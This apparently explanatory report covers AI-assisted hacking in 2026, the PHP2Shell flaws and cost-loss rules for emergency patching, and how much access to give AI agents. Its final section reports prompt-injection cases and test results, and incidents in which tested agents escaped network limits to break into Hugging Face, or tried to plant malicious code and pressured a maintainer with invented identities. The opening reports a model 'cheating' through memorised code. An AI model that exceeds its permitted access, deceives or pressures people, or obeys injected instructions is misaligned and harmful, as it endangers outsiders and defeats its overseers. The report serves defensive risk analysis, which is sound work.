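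Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. A model that has memorised the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. This method doesn't work for most real flaws, because they are usually in the original as well, so the test probably overstates how well GLM-5.3 finds new ones.

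### Lambert's argument, step by step

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on 6 October that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. People had warned of mass disruption if a model like Mythos Preview fell into the wrong hands.
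2. GLM-5.3 is as capable as that model.
3. Anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for more than a month.
4. There was little public evidence that much had changed.
5. So the warnings were wrong, and an open Mythos Preview would have brought more attacks without a "step change in risk".

Premise 1 describes Wiblin's warning fairly but makes Anthropic's sound more definite than it was. Premise 2 is roughly right for writing exploits, if Anthropic's test is a good guide, but doubtful for carrying out a whole attack. Premise 3 is true.

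The conclusion about April doesn't follow even if all four premises hold. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, the participants in Project Glasswing had spent months searching their own software and had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Attackers with the same model in April would have faced software with none of those flaws fixed. The defenders' head start was limited, since maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects by November. Still, the quiet September is evidence about attackers facing partly repaired software, and those conditions are more favourable to Lambert's argument than the ones he described.

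### How much a quiet month can show

A month is also short compared with the time attackers need to build tools around a new model, choose targets and break in. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a working attack built with GLM-5.3. The model needed only 12 to 48 hours to write each exploit, but the attack was published two months after the weights came out. Some of that delay was probably to give Mozilla time to fix the flaw.

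Victims then need time to notice an attack. Ransomware gangs announce themselves to demand payment, so a wave of ransomware would show up within weeks, but spies try to stay hidden. The intruders who tampered with SolarWinds' network-management software in 2020 went unnoticed for about nine months. Anthropic took two months to publish its account of the Claude Code espionage campaign, even though it could read the attackers' prompts. Nobody can read the prompts sent to a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3, so investigators may be unable to tie attacks to the model even if attackers use it heavily. The lack of attributed attacks is therefore weak evidence that attackers aren't using it.

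Bayes' rule gives a sense of how much a quiet period should count. Suppose a CISO thinks the disaster forecast is as likely to be right as wrong. If it is right, there is a 50% chance that a serious attack begins in the first month, and a 40% chance that such an attack also becomes public in that month. The chance of seeing it is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, and the chance of a quiet month is 80%. If the forecast is wrong, the month is certain to be quiet. After a quiet month, the probability that the forecast is right is

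0.8 / (0.8 + 1) ≈ 44%.

Over six months the two chances might rise to 95% and 85%, which would leave a 19% chance of quiet even if the forecast is right. Six quiet months would then lower the probability that it is right to 0.19 / (0.19 + 1), or about 16%. These inputs are invented, but they show that Lambert was right to count quiet against the forecast but concluded too much from five or six weeks of it.

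### The partial revision

The quiet ended in late October with a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that became known as "Black October". They included flaws in the programming language PHP and in GitLab, a software development platform. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), a podcast released on 25 October, Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong and what would change their minds.

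Five days later, Lambert wrote that he still largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" was probably the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software, and he gave more credit to people who had soberly predicted a period of instability. He thought technology companies were having to work much harder, but that public infrastructure was not going down.

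The disclosures are weak evidence against Lambert, because defenders are often the first to find the flaws that get disclosed. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one step towards harm. The Firefox attack works only on people who visit the attacker's website. A bigger problem is that he decided what "fine" meant after seeing the events, and those who predicted disaster hadn't defined it beforehand either.

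They could have agreed on a test in August. The thresholds below are only examples, for the six months to the end of February 2027. For comparison, overall claim frequency in 2025 rose by 3% at the insurer Coalition and by 7% at the insurer At-Bay.

| Measure | Counts against "disaster" | Counts against "fine" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency of cyber insurance claims, compared with a year earlier | Up by less than 25% | More than doubled |
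| Hospitals, power or payments down for over a day, with evidence that attackers used AI | No cases | Cases in several countries |
| Share of investigated break-ins that used a previously unknown flaw | About the same | At least tripled |

Results in between would suggest that AI had made existing kinds of attack more common without causing a disaster. That is close to what Lambert expected and to what OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned of on 17 August, when he wrote that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The two men disagreed more about how worried to be than about what would happen.

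### Official reports from the autumn

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models, or with illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It also said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

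This is the best official evidence about AI, because the agency specifically described AI-assisted attacks and what the attackers used. But the agency gives no growth rate, and "cheap open models" covers many models besides GLM-5.3, so the rise might have happened without it.

Japan has more precise figures on the number of breaches, but they are less informative about AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than 7, or nearly an eightfold increase. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but this is a suspicion rather than a count. An increase this large is very unlikely to be ordinary variation, but the number of separate attacks may have risen much less, because one break-in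 at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file their own reports.

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The warning is relevant to the disaster forecast because of these targets, but it doesn't give the number of successful attacks or the damage they did, so a power company can't use it to estimate its losses.

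Together the reports undermine Lambert's fourth premise. The NCSC dates the start of the rise to September, and Japan's surge was under way while Lambert was writing his essay. There was little public evidence because officials had not yet published it. The reports still support his view that the change would be an acceleration. The NCSC said that good practice would stop nearly everything, which it could hardly have said if attackers had been using Mowshowitz's cornucopia of unknown flaws on a large scale. So far Chmura's forecast of more attacks on known, unpatched flaws has held up best, at least in its first half.

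### Who bears the increase

If the attacks are familiar ones made easier to carry out, they should do the most damage where the familiar defences are missing. Murphy and Stone (2025) predicted this a year earlier in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. They call companies with old software, few security staff and slow patching "trailing-edge organizations". They argue that many of these companies have avoided serious attacks because criminals had too few skilled people to attack everyone and picked more profitable victims.

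Suppose an attack takes $5,000 worth of a criminal's skilled labour and succeeds 2% of the time. Attacking a small manufacturer that would pay $100,000 brings in $2,000 on average, so the attacker leaves it alone. Attacking a large company that would pay $5 million brings in $100,000 on average, so that company is already a target. If AI cuts the cost of an attack to $500, the manufacturer becomes a target too. The actual cost of running the models is low. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6.

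Small companies can't count on AI helping defenders as much as attackers. Murphy and Stone draw on a 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who asked what happens when both sides invest more. If a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker finds a share *a* while the defender independently finds and fixes a share *d*, the attacker can use 100 × *a* × (1 − *d*) of them.

| Attacker finds | Defender fixes | Flaws the attacker can use |
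| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 50% | 10% | 45 |

The attacker gains when both sides move from 10% to 50%, but the defender gains when both move from 50% to 90%. A large software company might plausibly reach the third row. A trailing-edge organisation is likely to end up in the fourth, because attackers get better tools while it fixes no more than before.

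Z.ai, by contrast, argues that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, instead of a few closed-model companies controlling them, Baptista and Chen report for Reuters. That is a good reason for openness where a team has engineers to act on the findings. But Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Most of these businesses already have fixes they aren't installing, so a tool that finds more flaws wouldn't help them much.

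### What a small team should fund first

A 60-person manufacturer with one IT administrator and an old production server that its maker no longer updates, for example, should start with patching. It should turn on automatic updates wherever it can and give the administrator paid time to patch internet-facing equipment within a day or two, because a patch shows attackers where to look for the flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but that some users haven't patched.

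The Firefox experiment shows how little time users can have to patch. With about $1,000 of computing, GLM-5.3 turned fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks on six consecutive releases. However, the Russian-language article *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's researchers spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed. Still, even the minority of British businesses that promise to patch within two weeks could be exposed for most of those two weeks.

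Faster patching would not have protected Firefox users before the update reached them, so the manufacturer also needs controls that work after an exploit succeeds. A second login step for email, remote access and administrator accounts is cheap and stops most uses of a stolen password. However, the Firefox attack could also steal session cookies, the files that keep users logged in, and a second login step may not stop an intruder who has one. The manufacturer should therefore log administrators out automatically after a short time.

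The old server will get no more patches, so the manufacturer should take it off the internet and separate it from the office network until it can afford a replacement. Next, the manufacturer should make offline backups and practise restoring them, because the company may not survive several weeks without its production records.

Only then would it make sense to pay an outside firm to watch for intrusions while the administrator is asleep. The manufacturer writes no software, so it has no use for an AI vulnerability scanner. It may benefit more from moving its email and shared files to a large cloud provider, whose engineers will patch those servers even when the administrator is on holiday.

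## Deciding on emergency action over the October 2026 PHP flaws

PHP is the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. The flaws were the best known of the "Black October" disclosures. Security teams had a few hours to decide whether to patch overnight, take sites offline or wait for the next maintenance window, before anyone knew whether attackers could use the flaws.

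### From a stalled fix to an early leak

Both flaws appear when PHP stops in the middle of a job. In the first, if a request hits PHP's memory limit at a particular moment, PHP can leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. In the second, a fatal error leaves PHP pointing at memory from an earlier request, which a later request can use. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), researchers used the first flaw to take over a server with default settings on one common setup.

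Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, ranked the finding among the most consequential security discoveries by AI. But a PHP developer had seen the first signs in 2024 while fixing a different problem. Nobody could show how to exploit the weakness then, and every proposed fix risked breaking other software, so the work stalled for months. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif reported a working attack on 11 August 2026, which it had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported it two weeks later. The AI-assisted audits mainly proved that a known weakness was dangerous, and PHP's developers then fixed it in ten weeks.

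The PHP developers planned to get the fix to the largest web hosts before announcing it. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, describes how the plan broke down two days before the release date. Rumours spread on social media, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. The software distributor Chainguard then released copies of the fix early, so attackers could study it while most users were still waiting. The developers brought the release forward by a day.

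Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Six weeks later, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted.

### Attempts and break-ins

Amazon later found that someone had tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but that officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of none that had worked. The number of attempts is a poor measure of danger, because one automated scanner can make a million. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) traced two days of attempts on OffSeq's own decoy servers to nine internet addresses. Those decoys only imitated a PHP server, so no attack on them could succeed.

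Most of the exploits in circulation didn't work on ordinary servers. Modern systems place a program's data at random memory addresses, and an attacker who can't predict the addresses usually crashes the program. Greig (2026) wrote in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* on 23 October that VulnCheck had built an exploit that got around this protection but knew of no other that did. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, attackers had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys by 26 October, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

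Real break-ins came to light three days later. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports that the monitoring firm GreyNoise saw at least six successful exploitations. According to another firm, Dream, a Chinese group started with a list of 19,000 firewalls that included PHP, chose 240 targets and broke into 24. Most of the attacks took place on 23 and 24 October. The group tailored its exploit to one make of firewall and combined it with a second flaw to get full control.

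So a skilled group needed two or three days after the fix to do what the automated campaigns couldn't. In November, Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) called the October flaws "widely exploited", though "widely attempted" would have been accurate.

### When emergency action is worth its cost

Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule for decisions like the one on 21 October. A fruit grower who hears a frost warning can pay to heat the orchard or risk losing the crop, and the right choice depends on both the chance of frost and the cost of heating.

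Let *p* be the probability of harm if the company does nothing, L the loss if harm occurs, C the cost of acting, and *e* the share of the loss that acting prevents. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p*L. Acting costs C for certain and leaves an expected loss of *p*(1 − *e*)L. Acting is cheaper when

C + *p*(1 − *e*)L < *p*L,

which simplifies to

*p* > C/(*e*L).

Suppose taking a web shop offline for a day costs $200,000, a serious break-in would cost $5 million, and going offline prevents 80% of that loss. Going offline is then worth the cost if the probability of a serious break-in is above 200,000/(0.8 × 5,000,000), or 5%.

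The company only needs to know whether *p* is above 5%. On the morning of 21 October, a CISO could reasonably have put the chance that attackers had a reliable exploit at 30%, the chance that they would then aim it at this company within a day at 20%, and the chance of a serious loss if they did at 50%. The product is 3%, which is too low to justify closing the shop. A colleague who had seen the leaked video could just as reasonably have thought a reliable exploit twice as likely, got 6% and closed it.

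Cheaper measures have much lower thresholds. If patching overnight costs $30,000 more than patching in next week's maintenance window, and has the same *e*, the threshold is 0.75%. Here *p* covers only the extra week of exposure. Before the patch arrived, administrators were sharing settings that might block the attack. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects several, along with a PHP developer's warning that only upgrading would work. If changing the settings cost $2,000 and prevented only 20% of the loss, the threshold would be 0.2%, so even a poor stopgap was worth trying for a few hours.

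### A bank, a hospital and a hobby site

The same warning can justify different actions at different organisations. These figures are invented.

| System to take offline for a day | C | L | *e* | Act if *p* exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank's online banking | $2 million | $100 million | 0.8 | 2.5% |
| Hospital's patient records | $1.5 million | $10 million | 0.8 | 19% |
| Hospital's public website | $10,000 | $1 million | 0.8 | 1.25% |
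| Hobby site | $50 | $200 | 0.9 | 28% |

The bank should act even if the probability of an attack is fairly small, because a thief could do so much damage. Japanese banks took services offline after such a warning. A hospital without its records has to cancel operations and work on paper, so shutting them down deliberately can hurt patients as an attack would. It should keep the records running, cut them off from the internet and close the public website, which costs almost nothing. Putting a money value on delayed treatment is uncomfortable, but a hospital that refuses to do so still has to decide whether to shut its systems down.

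The table counts only the owner's losses, and on that basis the hobbyist can apparently ignore the flaws. But some of the attackers were trying to recruit servers into botnets (networks of hijacked machines that attack others). If a hijacked site would do $2,000 of damage to other people, including that damage in L lowers the hobbyist's threshold from 28% to 2.5%, the same as the bank's. That is a good reason for the advice in WordPress' *Critical PHP Security Release* (2026) that site owners act at once.

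PHP's developers faced a similar decision when a third flaw emerged that week. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* that they left the fix for a routine release because the flaw needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings. A second emergency release would have meant another night's work for millions of administrators. Waiting was sensible because *p* was so low, even though *L* was no smaller.

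### Why a quiet week doesn't settle the argument

If the true probability of harm was 10%, the web shop was right to close, even though nine times out of ten nothing would have happened if it had stayed open. Closing for each of twenty such alarms would cost $4 million and prevent $8 million in expected losses, although eighteen of the closures would probably look pointless afterwards.

A CISO can compare the probabilities assigned to a long series of past alarms with what happened. The best evidence about a single alarm comes from organisations that didn't act on it.

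| Evidence | Points to a false alarm | Points to successful prevention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break-ins on unpatched servers that attackers could reach | About as rare as on patched ones | Far more common than on patched ones |
| Attack tools that investigators recover later | They fail on ordinary servers | They work, but arrived after most targets had patched |
| Searches of servers patched late | Nothing hidden | Attackers had left a way back in |

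By 22 October, only about 1 million publicly reachable PHP services ran a fixed version, while over 41 million still ran an affected one, according to figures from the scanning company Censys cited by Greig. Some of the 41 million were probably safe, because operating-system suppliers often add a fix without changing the version number. Still, a few dozen known break-ins among that many targets suggest that the first week was quiet mainly because the flaws were hard to exploit, rather than because servers had been patched.

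The comparison is imperfect because secrecy also protected the unpatched servers. Whittaker (2026) had expected a wave of hacks and, in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the better outcome to luck and an embargo that largely held. If Calif had published its working exploit in August, companies that were slow to patch might have fared much worse. The large hosts had also received their fixes early, which removed many of the best targets from the comparison.

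Some break-ins may still be undetected. On 22 of the 24 firewalls in Dream's report, the attackers only installed a web shell (a hidden page that lets them return). A company that patched late should look for one before concluding that the delay did no harm.

Patching overnight was right on almost any reasonable estimate of *p*. Going offline before the fix existed was defensible for a bank but doubtful for many other organisations. Once the fix was out, they had little reason to stay offline longer than it took to install and test it.

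### Ranking flaws in an ordinary week

Most flaws never become emergencies, and no team can patch all of them at once. Software developers and researchers published about 48,000 new vulnerabilities in 2025. That year, the US government added 245 entries to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and VulnCheck, which uses more sources, found the first evidence of exploitation for 884. These counts equal 0.5% and 1.8% of the year's new vulnerabilities, though some of the exploited flaws were older. A 2024 analysis by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, estimated that attackers had ever exploited about 6% of all published flaws.

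Teams use three main aids to find the few that matter:

- The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. It reflects how easy a flaw is to attack and how much damage an attack could do, and its widely used base score doesn't estimate whether anyone will try. Analysts can also disagree. PHP's developers gave the October flaws 9.2, while the security firm watchTowr gave them 10.
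- The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw somewhere in the next 30 days. A statistical model updates the scores daily.
- The US catalogue lists flaws with reliable evidence of exploitation and sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix them.

FIRST, the industry body that maintains the two scoring systems, compared them on 139,473 flaws in October 2023. Attackers tried to exploit 3,852 of these over the following 30 days.

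| Rule | Flaws to patch | Share of exploited flaws covered | Share of patching spent on exploited flaws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 82% | 4% |
| Patch everything with an EPSS score of 10% or more | 3,735 | 63% | 65% |

The EPSS rule needed less than a twentieth of the work but missed more than a third of the exploited flaws. These results come from FIRST's test of its own product, and the 10% cut-off won't suit every system. Suppose patching one internet-facing server costs $500 and would prevent 80% of a $5 million loss. By the cost–loss rule, patching is worth the cost if the company's own chance of harm is above 1 in 8,000. That chance is much lower than the EPSS score, which is the chance that anyone, anywhere, suffers an attack. Even so, a modest score could justify patching such a server, while a high score may not justify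 any action on an isolated test machine.

The PHP flaws also showed the risk of waiting for confirmation. The US government added them to its catalogue in the week of 26 October, after most of Dream's firewall break-ins. Published exploit code, one of the inputs to EPSS, isn't a reliable early sign either. Sanabria, a security practitioner, said in the second week that none of the public PHP exploits he knew of seemed to work, while two security firms apparently had working ones they hadn't released. He advised patching internet-facing websites first and treating PHP inside routers, storage devices and other equipment as low risk unless untrusted networks could reach it.

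Organisations are slow to fix even flaws that attackers are known to use. In Verizon's 2025 breach report, organisations had completely fixed only about 54% of the exploited flaws it tracked in firewalls and similar network-edge devices, and the median fix took 32 days. Cisco's researchers estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never get a patch. Many run versions that PHP's developers no longer support.

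### Has time to exploit fallen from years to hours?

Time to exploit is the interval between a vulnerability becoming public and its first known use in an attack. The Zero Day Clock, a website run by security executive Sergej Epp, puts this interval at more than two years for flaws from 2018 and at hours for recent ones. If attackers now always strike within hours, a 30-day patching rule is nearly useless.

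The average covers only flaws that somebody has exploited, so it doesn't describe the other 90-odd per cent. For recent years, it is also skewed towards quick attacks. Suppose that every year attackers first use half of the exploited flaws after 10 days and the other half after three years. For flaws published in 2018, the average is about 550 days. For flaws published in early 2026 and counted that December, the average is 10 days, because only the quick half has been exploited by then. A chart by year of publication would show a collapse even though attackers' behaviour hadn't changed.

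Old dates can mislead in the other direction, because the US catalogue began only in November 2021. If a dataset treated the listing date as the date of first exploitation, any flaw from 2018 would seem to have gone unused for about three years, even if criminals had exploited it within a week.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found a smaller fall, starting from two months instead of two years. *How Low Can You Go?* (Charrier and Weiner, 2024) puts the average at 63 days in 2018–19 and 5 days in 2023. Of the 41 flaws in its 2023 data that attackers first used after a patch was available, 12% were exploited within a day and 44% took more than a month. In VulnCheck's data, the share exploited on or before the day of publication rose from about 24% in 2024 to 29% in 2025. VulnCheck groups flaws by when evidence of exploitation appeared, so its recent figures don't leave out the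 slow cases in the same way.

Almost every definition would give a different result for the PHP flaws. The first known attempt came four days before the fix, and most of the known firewall break-ins came two or three days after it. Counting from the first signs in 2024 gives about two years. The affected versions go back to PHP 5.4, released in 2012, so an attacker who found the flaw early could have had fourteen years to use it.

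A fairer measure would be the share of each year's published flaws that attackers exploit within 30 days, because every year's flaws would have the same time to be exploited. The existing datasets all show that attackers have got faster, and GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits, each written within 48 hours, make further acceleration plausible. This evidence supports taking a day or two to patch the few flaws that are both reachable and likely to be targeted, but it doesn't support patching everything within hours.

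### Speed, fewer exposed systems or spare staff

Removing a system from the internet protects it when patching can't, either because there is no patch yet, as on 17 October, or because the system will never get one. It also protects equipment whose owner doesn't know it contains PHP, and firewalls like those in Dream's report, where the customer may have to wait for the manufacturer's fix. A company should therefore first list what outsiders can reach, then disconnect old servers and put administration pages behind a private network. Much of this takes staff time rather than new software.

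The public website has to stay reachable, so the money there should go to faster deployment: automated tests, a way to update many servers at once, and a way to undo an update that breaks something. These also help with ordinary patching, so the spending is useful even in a year without an emergency.

Emergencies seem to be getting more frequent. Four weeks after the October release, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that one of them had become public two days after the October patches. Another flaw, which Arghire (2026) describes in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, came days later and reopened the original route of attack. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI has drawn up a five-stage plan for handling more such discoveries.

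That still doesn't justify a standing emergency team at most companies. If each emergency takes 80 hours and there are six a year, the total is 480 hours, about a quarter of one person's working year. But if each has to be finished in two eight-hour days, it needs five people at once. Five new hires would be idle, or on other work, for most of the year. A company can instead train existing staff from other teams, pay them to be on call and agree beforehand which projects will stop.

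Automation also reduces the number of people needed. If it cuts the work from 80 hours to 16, one person can finish in the same two days. A company that still updates its servers by hand should pay for automation before a larger on-call rota.

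## Deciding how much access to give AI agents

Companies that connect AI agents to email, customer records and payment systems are exposed to prompt injection, in which outsiders plant instructions in the text an agent reads. PHP's developers were able to fix the October flaws, but prompt injection may never have a complete fix. An agent can also go beyond its task on its own. In either case the damage depends mostly on what the agent can reach, so a CISO can limit both risks by restricting the agent's access.

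### Why models follow instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection resembles an older attack on databases called SQL injection. A carelessly built website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, so a visitor who types a command can get the database to run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text as data, whatever it contains.

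David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's NCSC, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models do not separate instructions from data. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from one long sequence that contains both the developer's instructions and the document it is working on. If a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, a candidate can hide a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. Training makes the model more likely to follow the recruiter than the CV but doesn't guarantee it, and an attacker can keep trying different wordings until one works.

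David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection. He calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that outsiders can trick it into misusing its authority. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be the wrong place for a language model. OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Both statements are consistent with the success rate of attacks becoming very low, though not zero.

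In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. This widely used product answers employees' questions using their company's email and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it could read that email alongside internal files and leak private data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers. The fix blocked one way of leaking data, but Copilot still had to read outside email and private files together to be useful.

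### How often injection works

The largest public test of indirect prompt injection was a competition run by the security firm Gray Swan AI with several AI laboratories and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action without giving the user any sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

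*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports Anthropic's published results for newer models from July 2026. The results come from a Gray Swan test that gives the attacker 15 attempts.

| Model | Attacks that succeed within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

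Opus 5's predecessor, Opus 4.8, had scored 5.5%. Schneier concludes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

OpenAI's own test ranks its models in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks hidden in content an agent processed succeeded an average of 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against Luna. A buyer who had seen only one of these tests could have picked the wrong model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since, so a CISO should ask for current figures and test their own company's setup.

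The number of attempts matters as much as the model. In the Gray Swan test, attacks on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20% with 15. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the figure for 15 attempts would be about 38%. Some scenarios must therefore be much easier to attack than others, and an attacker who can choose will look for the easy ones.

Filters and other added safeguards can help a great deal. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 in a web browser succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. With Opus 5, attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios. That is impressive, but even if those scenarios were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%.

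Safeguards did much less against a persistent attacker in an earlier test, in which a Claude model controlled a computer screen. According to VentureBeat, an attacker given 200 attempts broke in 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. Willison (2026) said that although another system had survived 6,000 attempts, this gave no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. He still advised against using agents where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

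### Many attempts, few recorded losses

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites figures from the security vendor Check Point, whose detections of injection hidden in outside content rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed.

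If 1% of the 100,000 messages an agent reads in a year contained an injection, and 3.77% of those worked, the agent would follow injected instructions about 38 times a year. Yet the insurer Resilience traced no losses to such attacks in the first half of 2026. Both could be true, since some detections are probably false alarms or researchers' tests, many real attempts are probably crude, and most agents may not yet have enough access to do expensive damage. Some victims may also not have noticed the attack, especially if the agent's answer looked normal.

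Established companies can also plant instructions for AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Chinese cloud company had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described this as an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop. A policy of letting agents trust text from well-known suppliers would not have stopped these prompts.

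### Agents that attacked outsiders during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. The models were supposed to work without internet access, but they got around the restriction and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days.

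OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models obtained limited private data from Hugging Face but the incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* says Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials, and found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets.

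Hard tasks were part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another through an improvised channel. The agents rarely gave up. Some already had the answer the test required, but wrongly believed they needed more and continued the intrusion without improving their score.

Days later, Britain's AISI had a related incident. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. This happened in nine of Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI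 found no resulting harm.

The nine runs shouldn't be treated as independent failures, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. That agent also planted instructions where other companies' AI systems might read them. An agent that exceeds its task can therefore be the source of a prompt injection against somebody else's agent.

AISI was unsure at first whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. When the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. In *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, Arghire (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's behaviour severe.

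### What the testers had switched off

Before the summer of 2026, a company could easily treat these risks as speculative. VentureBeat wrote that security teams had regarded prompt injection as theoretical, and AISI used the same word for deception by an agent pursuing a goal. Fortune (2026) called the Hugging Face breach the first significant autonomous AI hack. Lowery (2026) argues in *Rogue AI agents aren’t flukes, they’re patterns* that the incidents reveal a gap in how companies govern AI. On this view, companies now have several real cases as reason to take the risk seriously.

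Sceptics reply that the testers had removed protections that ordinary users have. Dubach writes that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI" and wants to separate what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. Comparing the conditions shows how much of this objection is right.

| Condition | OpenAI's test | AISI's test | A typical company's agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filters that block hacking | Off | Off | On in most commercial models |
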